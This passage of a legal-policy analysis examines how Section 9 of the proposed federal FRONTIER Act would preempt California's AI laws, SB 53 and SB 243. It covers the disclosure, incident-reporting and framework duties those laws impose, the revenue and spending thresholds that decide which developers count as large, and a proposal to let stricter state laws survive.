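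Section 9(c) protects several kinds of state law. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, and regulate companies and people that deploy or use AI systems, provided they don't impose training, evaluation or release duties on developers. They could also protect minors from harm caused by AI, including through age checks, parental controls and rules on sexual or self-harm content, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI.

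The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier law as the bill's targets. The bill's text is less clear, because it doesn't define "new". California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. A developer could answer that the bill forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, which would mean little if every existing law were exempt.

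Assuming that the bill does reach existing laws, it would probably affect California's duties like this:

| California duty | Would section 9 block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a framework and transparency reports | Almost certainly, as far as they concern catastrophic risk | The first area covers these disclosures |
| SB 53: report incidents and internal-use risks | Almost certainly | The first and third areas cover these reports |
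| SB 53: follow the published framework | Unclear | The three areas cover disclosure, audits and reporting, but don't mention this duty |
| SB 53: protect whistleblowers | Probably not | None of the three areas covers employees' rights |
| SB 243: maintain a crisis protocol | No | It concerns individual users, not catastrophic risk |
| SB 243: report crisis referrals to the state | Arguable for a company that trains its own model | The third area covers "safety or security incidents" |
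| Adam's Law | Almost certainly not | The bill protects laws on harm to minors |

The bill could arguably preempt the crisis referral report that SB 243 requires. The bill calls the third area "frontier AI incident reporting", and most of its examples concern stolen weights or catastrophic harm. But one part of the definition covers safety incidents involving any AI model, without requiring a catastrophe. A company like OpenAI, which both trains models and offers chatbots, might argue that this part covers a count of suicidal conversations. The exception for minors wouldn't fully answer that argument, because SB 243 also counts adults. California would probably win, since a referral can show that a safeguard worked, but clearer drafting would avoid the dispute.

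If the FRONTIER Act preempted SB 53, federal rules would replace much of it. Like SB 53, the Act would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it would add a yearly independent audit. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model without SB 53's requirement of death or injury, so the July attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below their threshold, might have qualified. California's Attorney General could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

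The federal bill and SB 53 would cover somewhat different companies. To count as large under the bill, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending would count as large under the bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI over those three years would no longer have to publish a framework, because the bill would block California's rule without applying its own.

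Under Section 9's division, the federal government would take over most of SB 53's duties, which apply to the developer wherever its users are. California would keep its rules on chatbot features, age checks and children's conversations, which a company can meet with a configuration used only in the state. Local configurations would become more useful, because companies would have a single federal framework for the model and up to 50 sets of state rules for products that use it.

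The same line could encourage states to require local filters for risks that are better addressed across the whole model. Section 9(b) doesn't mention filters, so a state could probably still order companies to run one against cyberattacks by users within its borders, but it couldn't require a developer to disclose how it manages the same risk across the whole model. A local filter gives Californians little protection from an attacker in Nevada, while officials might at least learn from the disclosure that the model was dangerous. States could still use local filters to protect children, for which they work well, but would have little power to prevent catastrophes.

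In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive, so federal law would set a minimum and California could keep requiring more. Courts would have to decide what "stricter" means, because SB 53 covers some companies that the federal bill doesn't, while the federal bill covers incidents that SB 53 doesn't. If they compared the laws duty by duty, a developer might have to follow parts of both. Part of that overlap would be easy to handle, because SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting.
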